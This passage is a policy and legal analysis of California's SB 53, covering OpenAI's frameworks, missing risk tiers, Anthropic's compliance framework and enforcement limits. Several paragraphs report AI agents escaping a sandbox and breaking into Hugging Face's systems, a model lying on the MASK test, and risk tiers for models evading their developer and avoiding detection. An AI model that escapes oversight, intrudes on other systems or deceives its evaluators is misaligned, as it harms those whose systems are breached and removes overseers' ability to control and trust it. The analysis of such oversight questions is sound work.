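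OpenAI would have a stronger defence against a charge of making misleading statements than against one of breaking its framework. If it sincerely and reasonably believed that the extra safeguards did not apply, the good-faith exception would cover its statement that it had activated the required safeguards. But if a court decided that the framework did require the extra safeguards, OpenAI's belief would not excuse its failure to activate them. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework.

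The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resurfaced in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so the safeguards were relevant, but they might not have prevented the attack.

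### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, three months after the first accusation, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to severe risks.

The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for every category except manipulation, where it says its approach is still exploratory. A Tier 2 model for loss of control, for example, can do an expert's work on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests.

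Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's second accusation, made in September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but its safety reports did not assign any of them a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53 during the year. If a court counted one violation for each of these releases, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

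OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level, and defines that level in much the same terms as Tier 3, so anyone who read the safety report could work out the missing tier. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers could not work out the tier for that risk from OpenAI's other ratings.

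OpenAI could also rely on the wording of its framework, which is looser than the accusation suggests. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that most of the loss-of-control tiers were exploratory, and it did not plainly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it did write that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of such assessments when it releases a model. So it would be better to ask OpenAI what assessment it made and where it published the summary than why it left out a tier. OpenAI might answer that other parts of its safety reports, such as the tests for self-improvement, were enough.

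The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly announced an action for penalties under SB 53 over either accusation. He served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. His office said it was investigating cybersecurity incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, and monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The announcement mentions neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor the missing tiers. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under unfair competition and public nuisance law.

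### Why companies keep two documents

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy before OpenAI did. It had endorsed SB 53, but in December 2025, just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy" and says it reflects what best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. So when Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from that policy in February 2026, it was not changing what it treated as its SB 53 framework.

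Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP. By her reading, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the law can enforce only Anthropic's vague commitments, not its detailed ones. Anthropic says the document covers its approach to safeguards, protection of model weights and response to incidents. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's thresholds. The compliance framework therefore covers a broader range of risks than the RSP, even if Gallagher is right that it requires less for each.

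OpenAI's binding text is cautiously worded too. The company says it "may" consult outside experts and will update its reports on models "as appropriate". It states firmly that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it decides what is acceptable, using "a holistic judgment". An attorney general would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this rule.

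A company has reason to avoid precise promises in a document that the state can enforce. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to such models. If SB 53 had already applied, the attorney general could easily have built a case on the 50 percent limit, and a lawyer advising xAI would have wanted to remove that limit from the framework.

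Google's framework made a less exact promise, which left more room for interpretation. It called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to the update, and later said it had conducted additional ones. Whether this satisfied the framework depends on how one reads it and on tests that outsiders cannot see.

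Companies have other reasons to write a separate compliance document. SB 53 and the EU code specify subjects that a framework must cover, and a company that operates in both places may want one text for both regulators. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework uses different definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the law's computing threshold. Companies were also weakening their voluntary policies before any of them was enforceable. Anthropic, for example, widened its escape clause in October 2024. The law probably gave companies another reason to be vague, but the timing of two documents does not show how strong that reason was.

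If every goal in the RSP became a legal duty, Anthropic might delete the goals it was least sure of reaching, and the public would learn less about its plans. This is a sensible reason to keep aspirations out of the binding text, but it does not justify leaving out safeguards that the company already has in place and expects to keep.

### What people can still expect of the voluntary text

A company that calls its policy voluntary must still keep the promises in it, but it has given people fair warning that it does not expect the state to enforce the policy. That warning should lower people's expectations of what the company will do more than their expectations of what it ought to do.

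At the Seoul summit in 2024, the major American developers also told governments that they would maintain and follow their safety frameworks. They were referring to the policies they already had or were about to write, before anyone had published a separate document for SB 53. A company that now ignored its voluntary framework could not answer people who remember that commitment by showing that it had complied with its SB 53 document.

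OpenAI has followed its older policy more visibly than its binding one. It assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, but left out the tiers from the document it had written for regulators. This is most likely because its staff already had tests and procedures built around the older policy. Such routines can keep a company following a voluntary commitment even after it has put its legal duties in a different document.

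The law may partly cover the voluntary documents too. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP and the Preparedness Framework arguably fit that description, whatever they are called. OpenAI strengthened this argument by writing that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", though it could reply that the law requires only one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. Either way, the ban on misleading statements applies to what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document. If a company claimed in a voluntary policy that a safeguard was running when it knew the safeguard was off, the attorney general could act on that statement.

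### How much the state can verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the general design of SB 53. It argues that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own safety practices, require them to disclose evidence and check their claims. It presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later laws, not as a final set of rules. Several contributors have since taken jobs related to the subject, including one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at California's Office of Emergency Services.

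So far, the law relies more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries, incident reports and complaints from employees, but SB 53 doesn't require routine audits or assign any agency to test models. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, although they must describe each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can subpoena a company for more information, but only if he has some reason to suspect it. Gallagher wants an independent body to write standards and outsiders to check compliance, as happens in financial accounting. She warns that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably find that it complied.

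The Carnegie report lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. This choice could substantially limit companies' incentive to promise less. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish "a compliant document", so Bonta could argue that a framework that describes its safeguards only vaguely does not really describe the company's approach. If he never makes that argument, companies will learn that they can use vague wording without being penalised.

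The authors also want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the law's definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A developer that loses control of its agents may therefore have no duty under this law to tell the state, even if the agents break into another company's systems.

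In August OpenAI asked California to close part of that gap by requiring developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought that stricter rules might protect the public and also create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards after the attack, so it was about to bear many of these costs anyway, and a law would impose them on its rivals too.

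The reporting threshold does not settle whether OpenAI followed its own framework before the attack. SB 53 requires frameworks to address the internal use of models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. OpenAI wrote in its list of security measures that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", which limits the data they can send out. An escape does not prove that this statement was false, because a restricted sandbox can still have a flaw. But the statement is specific enough for the state to compare with OpenAI's practice.

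### The current text and the original promise

A company can avoid most of these disputes by changing its framework first. If OpenAI had added its condition about long-range autonomy to the Preparedness Framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had nothing to report. OpenAI would only have had to publish the new wording and a justification. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a change or set a standard for the justification. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the law in effect lets companies adopt any plan they like, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

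SB 53 would not have protected the pause pledge either, even if Anthropic had named the RSP as its framework. In February 2026, the law would have required Anthropic to publish version 3.0 and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic did both on the first day, though it had no legal duty to. People who had chosen jobs or dropped political demands because of the old pledge would have had no claim under the law, and the attorney general would have had no ground to object.

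SB 53 sets a weaker deadline for publishing changes than Anthropic's original amendment clause did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish any change to the RSP before acting on it, whereas SB 53 gives companies up to 30 days after making a change. A developer might therefore release a model under a rule the public has not yet seen. If it described the old rule as current in the meantime, that could be a misleading statement.

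SB 53 thus gives legal force to a predictive expectation. People can expect a company to follow its current framework or to tell them within a month that the framework has changed. The law does not help someone who thinks the company still owes it to them to follow an earlier version. Under SB 53 the company can release itself by changing the framework, whereas on the authority account of promising, only the person who received a promise can release the promisor.

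A company can still take on stricter obligations through what it writes in its framework. In its new framework, OpenAI "commits to ensuring" that the document is state of the art, the standard in the EU code. Because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that document, Bonta could argue that the EU standard now applies in California too, and that a weaker version would breach it. OpenAI could delete the sentence, but it would have to publish a reason and would still have to satisfy the EU.

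SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework in force at the time, so publishing a new one does not excuse earlier violations. Suppose OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework in February 2026, and that was then its framework under SB 53. The attorney general could still sue over the violation after OpenAI published a replacement in May, based on the version in force when OpenAI released the model.
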